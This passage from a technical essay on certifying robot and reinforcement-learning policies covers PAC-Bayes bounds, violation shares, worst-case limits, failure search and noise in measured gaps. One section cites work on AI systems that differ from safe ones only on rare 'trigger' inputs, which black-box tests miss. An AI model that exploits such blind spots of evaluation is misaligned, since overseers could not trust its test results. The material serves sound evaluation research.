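| 100 | 0.049 | 0.087 | 0.178 |
| 500 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.135 |
| 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.088 | 0.121 |
| 10,000 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.096 |

With 100 training environments, the robot's collision rate in new environments was nearly double its training rate or higher. A developer who reported the training rate would have badly misled the customer, while the guarantee overestimated the risk of collision. With 10,000 training environments, any gap between the training and new environments is too small to see in these figures.

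After training on 100 environments, a more flexible steering rule with ten adjustable parameters did slightly better in new ones, with a cost of 0.075. Its guarantee was weaker, at 0.224.

In the second experiment, a neural network chose the grasp for a simulated arm picking up objects. Training on 2,000 objects gave an upper bound of 0.294 on the failure rate, or at least 70.6% success. On 1,000 new objects, the arm succeeded 82.0% of the time. A network of the same design trained without the complexity term succeeded about 78.0% of the time, which Majumdar and colleagues take as a sign of greater overfitting.

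They add that training without the term gives no guarantee. The training data can't provide one in that case, but the test objects can. With 1,000 fresh objects, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99% confidence that the arm's true success rate is at most 4.8 percentage points below its measured rate. The true rate is therefore at least 77.2%, a better guarantee than the 70.6% from PAC-Bayes. If the other network were tested on the same 1,000 objects, its guarantee would be about 73%, also above 70.6%. An evaluator who can get 1,000 new environments should test the policy in them.

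A direct test is also preferable because the PAC-Bayes guarantee is for a policy drawn at random from the posterior and may not hold for the single policy a company installs. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical uses may call for a single deterministic policy and leave that case to future work.

They also flew a small drone past obstacles. Training on 1,000 simulated environments gave a guarantee of 88.6% success, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This is encouraging, but 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. The guarantee also covers only environments from the simulator's distribution, which may not match the real room.

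One version of the theorem allows the training and test distributions to differ, provided the developer can put an upper limit on their divergence in advance. In a variant of the driving task where test obstacles were larger on average, 5,000 training environments gave a guarantee of 80.3% success, and the measured rate was about 91.8%. The researchers could calculate the divergence in this case because they had written both distributions.

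*Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) reports that robotics researchers increasingly use PAC-Bayes bounds to certify policies and as training objectives. It stresses that the guarantee depends on how the environments were sampled.

### Similar guarantees for different questions

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) mostly surveys results on how many episodes an algorithm needs before its policy is close to the best possible one in a single environment. "PAC" in the title of a reinforcement learning paper often does not refer to a guarantee about new environments.

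*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) bounds performance on new trajectories in the same environment, not on new environments. The bound accounts for the dependence between steps within a trajectory through the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the state of the process barely depends on where it started. The uncertainty term in the bound grows with the square root of the mixing time and shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories.

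Earlier bounds of this type required a number of trajectories that grew with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), while the new bound requires only the first power. At γ = 0.99, that replaces a factor of 100 million with a factor of 100. On four simulated robots, the guaranteed return rose along with the measured return during training. However, the mixing time has to be estimated, and Zitouni and colleagues warn that underestimating it makes the guarantee overconfident.

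The warehouse company could use such a bound to get a guarantee about later shifts in A from data on a thousand earlier ones. The bound would give no information about a sixth warehouse, however many shifts the robot worked in A. The method of Majumdar and colleagues requires independent environments. It treats the whole trajectory in each environment as a single result, so dependence between steps doesn't matter.

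Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compare training with deployment, where the environment may differ. At each step, they measure how much value the agent loses by taking its chosen action instead of the best one, assuming that it acts optimally afterwards. They call the sum of these losses over an episode the "rational risk". Each loss is the best attainable value now, minus the sum of the reward received and the best attainable value at the next step. When the losses are added up, the intermediate values cancel in expectation, leaving the best attainable return minus the policy's own return, which is the regret defined earlier.

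The rational risk gap is the difference between this risk in deployment and its average over training episodes. (The training average uses states visited by earlier versions of the policy, so it isn't exactly the final policy's regret.) Qian and colleagues bound the gap by a sum of terms, two of which come from the change of environment:

2L_s H · W₁(starting states) + 2H² L_s(L_p + 1) · W₁(dynamics).

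H is the number of steps in an episode. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. L_s limits how quickly value changes between nearby states, and L_p limits how quickly a change in dynamics spreads to the states visited. Doubling the episode length doubles the first term and quadruples the second. The remaining terms depend on the number of training episodes, the number of actions and the flexibility of the value functions. One of them doesn't shrink with more episodes, so the bound stays above zero even if the environments are identical and the training data is unlimited.

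The experiments used two small grid games, Taxi and Cliff Walking. During training, but not deployment, the game replaced up to 70% of the agent's actions with random ones. The gap grew with the replacement rate. A penalty on large network weights reduced it from 35.3 to 15.1 in Taxi and from 206.7 to 150.1 in Cliff Walking, averaged over five runs. The Taxi figure without the penalty had a standard deviation of 22.9, so the size of that improvement is uncertain. These tests compare one training environment with one deployment environment and have no separate safety cost. They support the claim that a larger shift harms performance more, but don't estimate performance over a distribution of environments.

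### When the average meets the budget and a site doesn't

The main weakness of the third view is that the average can meet the budget while individual sites exceed it. The five warehouses have an average cost of 21.8, which is within budget, but Warehouse D is over. Testing more sites wouldn't fix this. If a fifth of all sites were like D and the rest like the other four, a larger sample would only make the evaluator more certain of the 21.8. The held-out gap wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would be zero if the training sites had the same mix.

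Defenders can answer that the average measures total harm. Over one shift in each warehouse, the robot has 109 near misses in total. A policy with 24 near misses per shift in every warehouse would meet the budget at each site but have 120 in total. If the company wants fewer near misses overall, the average correctly ranks the first robot higher. But the budget applies to each site, so the robot still exceeds it in D despite the lower total.

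### Counting violations

The third view has a good reply to this objection, which is to average something else. Define the violation indicator

V(π, e) = 1 if J_c(π, e) > d, and 0 otherwise.

The indicator's average over the distribution is the share of environments where the policy exceeds the budget. In the five warehouses this share is 20%, and slack in A cannot reduce it. Because the indicator lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality applies without assuming an upper limit on cost. If 12 of 600 random sites exceed the budget, the company can say with 95% confidence that at most 7% of all sites do. An exact binomial calculation lowers this to about 3.2%, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose when the share is close to zero. If no sampled site exceeds the budget, the 59 sites from the tail bound are enough to show with the same confidence that the share is at most 5%.

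Averaging the indicator therefore gives the guarantee of the second view. Majumdar and colleagues already used an indicator, since their cost was 1 for any collision.

In *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021) combine the average over environments with a worst case over disturbances such as wind. For each manoeuvre they compute a "funnel", a region that contains every path the disturbances could cause, and they base the cost on whether the whole funnel stays clear of obstacles. The cost is graded, not pass-or-fail, so its average is not a failure rate. For a simulated car on a busy highway, 4,000 training environments gave a bound of 16.23% on the average cost, and the measured cost with disturbances was 14.44%. A planner trained without funnels had a bound of 16.66%, but its cost rose to 17.38% once the researchers added disturbances.

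Gurgen and colleagues interpret the 16.23% bound as success in at least 83.77% of new environments. But their cost is 1 − k/10, where k is the number of manoeuvres, out of ten, that the car completes before a collision. A crash during the last manoeuvre gives a cost of only 0.1, so the average cost could be 0.1623 even if the car crashed in every environment. The bound limits how early crashes happen on average. To limit how many environments have a crash, the cost would have to be an indicator, equal to 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise.

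Like a quantile, the indicator does not measure how severe a violation is, so a site with a cost of 25.1 counts the same as one with a cost of 310. A developer who trains against the indicator alone has no reason to reduce the cost at a site that will exceed the budget anyway, and might let it rise.

The average violation accounts for how far costs exceed the budget, but not for slack below it. For the five warehouses it is 6/5, or 1.2. Dividing it by the share of sites in violation gives 6, the average excess among the sites that exceed the budget. If D's cost were 310, the share would still be 20%, but the average violation would be 57. As with CVaR, a sample can bound the average violation only if the evaluator knows an upper limit on the cost. The company can report the share with a guarantee that needs no such limit, and report the average violation alongside it with whatever upper limit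 it can justify.

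## Whether a finite sample can reveal the worst environment

A random sample of environments can bound a quantile, a share or, if the results have a known range, an average. The worst-case view depends on the lowest return and the highest cost in the whole set, as do the true return gap and violation gap. When the set is too large to test in full, no amount of random testing can establish those extremes without further assumptions.

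### Two policies that look the same

Suppose one policy has a cost of 20 at every site. A second policy also has a cost of 20 at most sites, but at a share p of them its cost is 400. Under the second policy, N independent random sites all show a cost of 20 with probability

(1 − p)^N.

When a test misses the failures, the evaluator has the same data for both policies and has to give both the same verdict. With p = 1%, a test of 59 sites misses them 55% of the time. This is consistent with the tail bound, which allows up to 5% of sites to be worse than any tested.

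If a policy fails at some share p of sites, testing more sites makes it more likely to find a failure, but no fixed number of tests is reliable for every p. When p is 0.1%, a test of 299 sites finds no failures 74% of the time.

Suppose someone claims that a method can turn N results into an upper limit on the highest cost, and that the limit is right at least 95% of the time for every policy. If all N costs are 20 and the method gives a limit below the highest cost physically possible, then some policy costs 20 at most sites but exceeds the limit at a share p of sites so small that (1 − p)^N is more than 5%. For that policy, the method is wrong more than 5% of the time. After N costs of 20, the only limit that satisfies the claim is therefore the highest cost physically possible, which the evaluator knew before testing. Limits on the gap between the highest and lowest costs have the same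 problem, since that gap is 0 for the first policy and 380 for the second.

Test averages can also mislead if failures are more common in deployment than in testing. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers an AI system that differs from a safe one only on certain "trigger" inputs. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that is tested with little snow and then used in a snowy region. Let ε be the probability of a trigger in testing and Δ the difference in average loss between the two systems in deployment.

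1. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, m random tests look the same for both systems.
2. The evaluator then makes the same estimate for both. Its errors in the two cases add up to at least Δ, so they average at least Δ/2.
3. For at least one of the systems, the expected error is therefore at least (Δ/2)(1 − ε)^m.

Srivastava proves a bound half this size with a slightly looser argument. If slick floors make up 1% of test sites but half of customer sites, and the robot always fails on them, Δ is 50 percentage points. After 59 tests, the expected error in the estimated failure rate is at least 14 points for this robot or for one that never fails.

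### Sampled ranges are too small

The tested sites are a subset of all sites, so the highest cost among them can't exceed the highest cost overall, and the lowest can't be below the overall lowest. If the evaluator measures each site without noise, the range over the sample therefore never exceeds the true range. (Noise inside each environment can push the measured range up instead.)

For results spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is easy to calculate. As in the tail view, the sampled range leaves out two of N + 1 pieces with the same average length, so on average it is

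1 − 2/(N + 1) = (N − 1)/(N + 1).

If returns are uniformly distributed across environments, the expected gap between the best and worst returns in a random sample of N environments is (N − 1)/(N + 1) of the full gap. This fraction is 0.905 for 20 environments and 0.667 for five. An evaluator who knew that returns were uniform could correct for the shortfall by multiplying the observed gap by (N + 1)/(N − 1), which would raise the five warehouses' return gap from 30 to 45.

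The correction fails when the distribution has a different shape. Suppose 1% of sites have a return of 0 and the rest are spread uniformly between 80 and 90. A sample of 20 sites misses all the bad ones 82% of the time. In those samples the corrected gap averages 10, while the true gap is 90.

### Assuming that similar environments give similar results

The two-case argument works because the second policy can fail at a site almost identical to one where it succeeds. Evaluators can rule this out by assuming Lipschitz continuity, meaning that the return changes by at most L per unit of distance between environments. Each environment is described by k parameters, such as floor friction, lighting and load, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two environments is the largest difference in any one parameter.

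A grid of tests then bounds the worst case. To keep the error within t, the evaluator divides the parameter space into cells of width 2t/L and tests the centre of each. Every environment is within t/L of a tested one, so its return is within t of a tested return. The true lowest return is at most t below the lowest one tested, and the true return gap exceeds the tested gap by at most 2t. With L = 1 and t = 0.05, the cells are 0.1 wide and the grid needs 10^k tests, which is 10 for one parameter, 1,000 for three and a million for six.

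Placing the tests more cleverly doesn't reduce this number in the worst case. *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021) presents a standard argument in which an imaginary "resisting oracle" puts the minimum in whichever cell the evaluator checks last. Comparing volumes gives the exact number. If every test returns the same value, each test rules out a drop of more than 0.05 only within 0.05 of itself, in a cube of volume 0.1^k. Fewer than 10^k such cubes can't fill the space, so some environment lies outside them all, and its return could be more than 0.05 lower.

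Random tests are less efficient than a grid because some cells get several tests before others get any. With two parameters, reaching all 100 cells with 95% confidence takes 757 random tests. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) proves that, with n random tests and k parameters, the largest distance from any point to its nearest test shrinks roughly as (ln n / n)^(1/k), so halving it takes more than 2^k times as many tests.

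The worst case is not always typical. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, study how many tests it takes to find and certify the maximum of a particular function f to within ε. They show that the number is nearly proportional to

∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)^k.

If f is the cost, environments with costs far below the maximum contribute little to the integral, since one test there rules out a large neighbourhood. With six parameters and ε = 0.05, the integral is about 6 if the cost peaks at one corner and falls by exactly the distance from it. If the cost is the same everywhere, the integral is 64 million, so a perfectly consistent policy takes the most tests to certify.

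An evaluator who only needs to check that the cost stays within a budget can use far fewer tests. Suppose the cost changes by at most 100 over the full range of the parameters. Finding the highest cost to within 5 could take a million tests with six parameters. But if the cost is 15 at every grid point and the budget is 25, an error of 10 is acceptable, so the cells can be twice as wide and 5⁶ = 15,625 tests are enough.

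All of this requires knowing L in advance. The steepest slope between two tested environments gives only a lower bound on L, because a steeper drop could lie between tests. Theory can supply a value, but it is usually very large. For example, suppose γ = 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the total variation distance between two environments is at most the distance between their parameters. With the Lobel and Parr bound from the worst-case view, finding the lowest return to within 5, on a scale of 0 to 100, then takes 941 tests for one parameter and about 885,000 for two.

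### Contact, collisions and thresholds

In robotics, there may be no finite Lipschitz constant L. *Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* (2024) explains that in the standard model of rigid contact, the force between two objects jumps when they touch, and friction jumps when the sliding velocity passes through zero. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) notes that the Lipschitz constant may be undefined when a robot only grazes a surface. It adds that this has rarely been a problem for its training method, but training doesn't need to guarantee anything about environments between the tested ones. *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems* (2017) finds that contact dynamics can create kinks in the best attainable value even when the cost function is smooth.

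For example, a warehouse robot might pass the corner of a shelf with a millimetre to spare and finish its shift with a return of 90. If the shelf stood two millimetres further out, the robot would hit it and finish with 10. A grid that tested shelf positions every centimetre could easily miss the change.

Designers also create jumps when they define costs. If a rule counts any distance under half a metre as a near miss, the cost is 0 at 51 centimetres and 1 at 49. *Agile But Safe* (2024), which describes a system for fast legged robots, started with a signal of 1 for a collision and −1 otherwise, then smoothed it by relabelling the last ten steps before each collision with values rising from −0.8 to 1. Without this change, the system's learned estimate of danger missed collisions at the sides of obstacles. However, an evaluator who has to count collisions still needs the original signal.

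Any L that holds for the cost also holds for the size of the violation, but not for the violation indicator, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the budget. An evaluator who uses a grid should therefore bound the cost first and then compare the bound with the budget.

Randomness inside an environment helps, because return and cost are averages over episodes. If the shelf's position varies evenly over one centimetre from shift to shift, the probability of a collision rises gradually as the average position moves outward. The probability still rises from 0 to 1 within a centimetre, so L is 100 per metre. Finding the highest collision probability to within 0.05 over a one-metre range of positions would take 1,000 tests for this parameter alone.

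### Extrapolating from the worst results seen

Extreme-value theory makes an assumption about the tail of the distribution instead of about neighbouring environments. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) explains that, for a wide class of distributions, the distribution of the highest of n independent results, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches one standard family as n grows. In practice, the analyst picks a high threshold and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which results exceed it. One parameter of this distribution determines whether the tail has an end, so the estimate of whether a worst case exists can depend on a handful of extreme results.

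Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a simpler version to predict how language models will respond to the most dangerous of many prompts. Each prompt corresponds to an environment, and the result is the probability p of a harmful response. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that in the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ decreases linearly with ψ. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If the warehouse robot's highest cost were about 18 among 10 sites and 22 among 100, a similar line would predict 26 among 1,000, which is over the budget even though no tested site exceeded it.

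The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a normal distribution fitted to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. The method is accurate enough to be useful so far beyond the data, but an evaluator would still need to allow a large margin for error.

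In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify two assumptions behind the method. The first is that the line stays straight as far out as deployment reaches. Normal, lognormal, Pareto and bounded distributions all violate this assumption. A cost with a physical maximum is bounded, so its tail must eventually bend. A straight line also never ends, so it can predict the worst of 1,000 sites but not the worst of an infinite set.

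The second assumption is that the tested environments include the kinds that will cause the worst results. Schwarzer and Niekum built a grid world in which 0.15% of layouts contain many traps. A test set of 96 layouts has no trap layouts 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 1,920 has about three on average. A line fitted to trap-free layouts describes only those layouts, so its forecast can be far too low. As in the two-case argument, a more sophisticated curve wouldn't help. They also tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, predicting the highest probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models.

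The proposed remedy is to train the policy until the forecast is accurate. In the grid world, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for higher return cut it by a factor of 15. With a further statistical correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for the proposed training and 26 for ordinary training. The proposed training requires scores from many task sets as large as the deployment set, so it suits a company that will need forecasts for many new groups of sites better than one that needs a single assessment.

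### Searching for failures

An evaluator can also use earlier results to choose the next test. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* how much this can reduce the testing needed. They trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes from random starting poses. An evaluator testing at random would therefore need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the agent's training had used.

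The researchers trained a network to predict falls from data on earlier versions of the same agent, which fell more often. They drew many random starting poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. For the median agent, the search took an average of 33 episodes. This method relies on the final agent failing in ways related to the earlier versions' failures. A cruder search, which reran the starting poses that had caused falls in training, found no falls for one of the five agents, although random testing showed that it could fall.

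Bayesian optimization searches without data from weaker agents. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, give each environment w a safety margin φ(w), which is negative if the policy fails there. For the warehouse robot, this could be the budget minus the cost. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, gives every untested environment a predicted margin m(w) and an uncertainty σ(w). The next test is the environment with the smallest value of

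m(w) − √β σ(w),

which is the lowest plausible margin. β sets how cautious the search is. After each test, the evaluator updates the model. The search ends when it finds a negative margin or when the lowest plausible margin over the whole set is above zero. In the second case, Ghosh and colleagues prove that the policy is safe in every environment with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is an error rate chosen in advance.

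This is consistent with the two-case argument because the theorem assumes that the margin, as a function of the parameters, has a norm below a known bound B. The norm measures how large the function is and how abruptly it changes, relative to the smoothness assumed in the model. The measurement noise must also have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. B plays the same role as L, and the test results can't establish it. If B is too small, the plausible range is too narrow and the search may stop too soon. The proof also requires the evaluator to find the exact minimum over the whole set, but in practice the researchers suggest approximate methods such as local searches from many random starting points.

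Combining several requirements can break the smoothness assumption even when each requirement is smooth. In a small test, the researchers searched for the minimum, about −0.06, of the larger of sin w + 0.65 and cos w + 0.65. With one Gaussian process for the combined function, the search missed the minimum in 5 of 15 runs, and in one run it settled on a point with a positive margin. With separate models for the sine and the cosine, it found the minimum in about five steps every time. For the warehouse robot, this would mean modelling return and cost separately and then combining the predictions.

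On a simulated robot arm with six uncertain parameters, the search with separate models consistently found more failures than random testing. In some of the ten repetitions, 200 random tests found no failures.

Some environments, such as objects for a robot to grasp, have no short list of parameters to search over. Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, train a network to compress each object into a short vector and rebuild the object from it. A second network predicts the policy's cost from the vector. The method then changes the vector to raise the predicted cost, with a penalty for moving too far, and builds a new object from the result. Starting from ordinary mugs, it produced mugs with smaller openings. The derivation assumes that the cost varies continuously. Ren and Majumdar consider this unreasonable for the true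 cost, so they use the predicted cost instead and limit how fast it can change.

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) similarly generate states that lie inside a lenient estimate of the safe region but outside a strict one. Both papers use the generated cases for training. An evaluator could use them as tests, but would have to run the policy in each one, because a high predicted cost does not mean the policy will fail. The evaluator would also have to check that the generated mug or state could occur.

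Every search depends on some pattern in the failures. Srivastava constructs a case with no such pattern, where triggers make up a share ε of inputs and are scattered as if at random. Each new test has a probability ε of finding a trigger, whatever the earlier tests showed, so m tests find one with a probability of at most mε. The humanoid search did so much better because dangerous poses resemble each other and the earlier versions had already fallen from similar poses.

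### What a search result is worth

One environment where the policy fails proves that it isn't worst-case feasible, however the evaluator found that environment. The evaluator has to confirm that the environment belongs to the declared set and run enough episodes to rule out bad luck. A search can also give a lower bound on a gap. If it finds one site with a return of 90 and another with 40, the return gap is at least 50.

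A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the policy fails somewhere, and the search misses failures a third of the time, as the single-model search did in the sine and cosine test. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a failure is still 25%. The evaluator could estimate the miss rate by running the search on earlier policies with known failures, but the new policy's failures may be harder to find.

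The evaluator also can't estimate how common failures are by counting those the search found. If 1% of sites have slick floors and half the search's tests are on them, a robot that always fails on slick floors and nowhere else will fail 50% of the tests but only at 1% of sites.

Weighting the results corrects the estimate when a search draws environments at random with known probabilities. If an environment has probability p(e) in the real distribution and q(e) in the search, each result gets the weight p(e)/q(e). The expected weighted failure rate is the sum over environments of q(e) × p(e)/q(e) × the failure probability in e, so q(e) cancels. In the warehouse example, each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the estimate returns to 1%. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 weighted episodes, compared with 510,000 ordinary ones, to estimate the failure rate to within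 a factor of three with 95% confidence.

Weighting the search results to estimate the failure rate only works if the search could select any environment where the policy can fail. Even then, if the predictor rates a dangerous environment as safe, the search rarely selects it, and a limited sample will often underestimate the failure rate. Bayesian optimization picks each test by a fixed rule, not at random, so there are no selection probabilities from which to calculate weights.

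A cleaner solution is to search with one set of environments and estimate risk with another. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, do this for policies that control industrial processes. Their search uses a Gaussian process to look for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, concentrating on conditions that are likely in deployment. A neural network turns the search results into a risk prediction p̂ for the policy. The researchers calibrate this prediction on about 500 other policies, using fresh scenarios drawn from the deployment distribution:

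1. Label each calibration policy y = 1 if it fails in more than 5% of its fresh scenarios, and y = 0 otherwise.
2. Calculate max(0, y − p̂), the amount by which the network underestimated the danger.
3. Find the value q that about 90% of these errors don't exceed.
4. Approve a new policy only if p̂ + q is at most 0.05.

If the method approves an unsafe policy, the network's error on it is 1 − p̂, which is at least 0.95 + q and so exceeds q. A new policy from the same source has an error above q at most 10% of the time, so the method approves an unsafe policy at most 10% of the time. The searched scenarios can't be used for this calibration because the search selected them for being near the boundary, so they overrepresent rare conditions.

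The guarantee limits unsafe approvals to 10% of all policies reviewed, not 10% of those approved. If the method approved only 20 of 100 policies, 10 of those 20 could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. In simulated tests on a paper machine and a chemical plant, 4.4% of approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival method. The figure rose to 19.4% when 30% of the deployment conditions differed from those specified. Jang and colleagues say their Gaussian process is practical only up to about five to ten parameters.

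The certificate doesn't cover the worst environment, because a policy that fails catastrophically in 1% of scenarios still counts as safe. It also requires hundreds of comparable policies, which the warehouse company doesn't have. The company can get the same separation more simply if it first repairs the failures a search finds and then runs the tail view's test on fresh random sites.

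## How noise inside each environment distorts the measured gap

The bounds on a new site's return or cost have mostly assumed that the evaluator knows the exact values at the tested sites. In practice, the evaluator draws N environments, runs k episodes in each, and uses the average over those episodes to estimate the return or cost there. If results vary between episodes with a standard deviation of σ, the average has a standard error, or typical error, of σ/√k.

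These errors largely cancel in an average over many environments, but they widen the measured gap between the highest and lowest returns, because the highest usually reflects some good luck and the lowest some bad luck.

### Gaps made of noise

Suppose the robot has a true return of 80 at each of 50 sites, and its return varies from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 10. After 20 shifts per site, each site's average has a standard error of 10/√20, or 2.24. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the 50 averages will typically be about 2.25 standard errors above 80, and the lowest about the same distance below. The expected measured gap is therefore about 10, although the true gap is zero.

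On average, noise either widens the measured gap between the tested sites or leaves it unchanged. The measured return of the site with the highest true return is correct on average, and the highest measured return is at least that high, so on average it is no lower than the highest true return. Similarly, the lowest measured return is on average no higher than the lowest true return. Testing more sites increases the error. When all sites are identical, the true gap is zero, but the expected measured gap is 5.2 with five sites and 13.6 with 500. Running more shifts reduces the error slowly. With 50 identical sites, cutting the expected gap from 10 to 1 takes 2,000 shifts per site instead of 20.

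Missing environments have the opposite effect, because a sample of sites usually leaves out the true extremes. Suppose the company has 100 sites whose true returns roughly follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, so the true gap is about 25. The expected measured gap is then:

| Sites tested | Exact returns | 20 shifts per site | 1 shift per site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 11.6 | 12.7 | 26.0 |
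| 50 | 22.5 | 24.6 | 50.3 |

Testing five sites for one shift each gives almost the right gap, but only because two errors happen to nearly cancel: missing sites shrink the measured gap and noise inflates it. Testing 50 sites in the same way doubles the measured gap. The errors need not cancel because the shortfall depends on how many sites the evaluator tests and how extreme the untested sites are, while the inflation also depends on σ and k.

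Fairness researchers have the same problem when they compare a model's performance between social groups. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) shows that noise inflates several measures of these differences, including the largest deviation and the variance. It warns that this inflation can lead developers to make unnecessary adjustments and makes comparisons between different ways of grouping people unfair.

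Subtracting the average squared standard error corrects the variance, a method the slides trace to Cochran in 1954. For the 50 identical sites, the measured variance averages 5 and the squared standard error is also 5, so the corrected variance averages zero. Replacing negative results with zero, as the slides do, brings back a little of the bias. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proposes a corrected variance estimate with its own measure of uncertainty. On a real dataset, the usual measures indicated statistically significant differences between groups, but these were no longer significant after correction.

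The range has no equally simple correction, because the amount noise adds to it depends on how much the sites truly differ. With 50 sites and 20 shifts each, noise adds 10 points if the sites are identical but only about 2 if their true returns have a standard deviation of 5.

### Costs near the budget

Near the budget, truncating violations at zero biases the measured violation upward, because a run of bad shifts counts as a violation but a run of good shifts counts as zero instead of a negative violation.

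Warehouse C has a true cost of 24 and a budget of 25, so its true violation is zero. If its cost varies between shifts with a standard deviation of 10, its average cost over a 20-shift test will exceed the budget about 33% of the time, and its measured violation will average 0.48. In Warehouse A, where the cost is 12, this bias is negligible. The bias grows when the evaluator takes the largest violation over many sites. If 50 sites all had a cost of exactly 25, the measured violation gap would average about 5.

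When accidents are rare, most tests can understate a site's violation even though the average over all tests overstates it. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and a site has a cost of 21 on 99% of shifts and 500 on the other 1%. Its expected cost is 25.79, so its true violation is 0.79. A test of 20 shifts has an 82% chance of including no bad shifts and measuring no violation. In the other 18% of tests, the measured violation is about 20 or more, so the average over all tests is about 4.

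Estimating the probability p of such a shift takes many episodes. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026), a paper on training policies that rarely exceed a cost limit, explains that the variance of the estimate, relative to p squared, grows in proportion to 1/p. For a standard error of a tenth of p, the evaluator needs 4,900 episodes if p is 2% and 99,900 if p is 0.1%.

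Fitting a normal curve to the costs can badly underestimate how often a policy exceeds its limit. Tangri and Calliess trained a simulated four-legged robot with a limit on energy use that was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal curve, the robot would exceed such a limit about once in a billion episodes. It did so in about 0.2% of them, roughly two million times as often. Their method uses Cantelli's inequality, which states that for any distribution the probability of being at least z standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + z²). At 6.1 standard deviations, this gives an upper bound of 2.6%, which is cautious but consistent with the observed rate. The evaluator still has to estimate the mean and standard deviation, and a small sample that misses the rare bad episodes will make both estimates too low.

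### Correcting for luck

One remedy is to calculate confidence intervals that hold at all tested sites at once. The evaluator uses a union bound, dividing the permitted error among the sites, as with several candidate policies. For 95% confidence over 50 sites, each interval can be wrong at most 0.1% of the time.

In the example with identical sites, the lowest measured return is typically about 75 and the highest about 85. Ordinary 95% intervals extend 4.4 points either way, from 70.6 to 79.4 and from 80.6 to 89.4. Because they don't overlap, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the sites differ. The corrected intervals extend 7.4 points and overlap widely. The extra width is modest, since even with five sites the intervals would need to extend 5.8 points. The Šidák correction, which Vincent and colleagues use to compare policies, allows an error rate of 0.1025% per interval instead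 of 0.1%, which makes almost no difference here.

The intervals cover only the tested sites. To make a claim about new sites, the evaluator can split the 5% error between sampling the sites and sampling within each site. With 72 random sites and upper limits on cost that hold jointly with 97.5% confidence, the highest limit covers at least 95% of all sites with 95% confidence. The method for learned models of sampled environments, described under the tail view, addresses the same two sources of error.

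Another remedy is to run fresh episodes at the site that looked worst. The old episodes tend to make that site look worse than it is because the evaluator used them to pick it. The new episodes played no part in the choice, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the policy's performance there. Vincent and colleagues similarly recommend running one set of episodes to test a policy's safety and, if it passes, a separate set to bound its performance.

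However, the site that looked worst may not be the true worst. The gap between fresh averages at the apparent best and worst sites is therefore too small on average, while the original gap is too large. With 50 sites, 20 shifts at each and a standard deviation of 5 between the sites' true returns, the true gap between the best and worst sites averages 22.5, the original gap 24.6 and the fresh gap 20.5. Reporting both measured gaps gives the reader an idea of how much of the original gap came from luck.

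Shrinkage uses no extra episodes. It moves each site's measured result toward the average of all sites, keeping only the fraction

ω² / (ω² + σ²/k)

of its distance from that average, where ω² is the variance of the true results between sites. The evaluator can estimate ω² with Cochran's subtraction. If ω is 5, σ is 10 and k is 20, the fraction is 25/30, and the original gap of 24.6 shrinks to 20.5, the same as the fresh gap.

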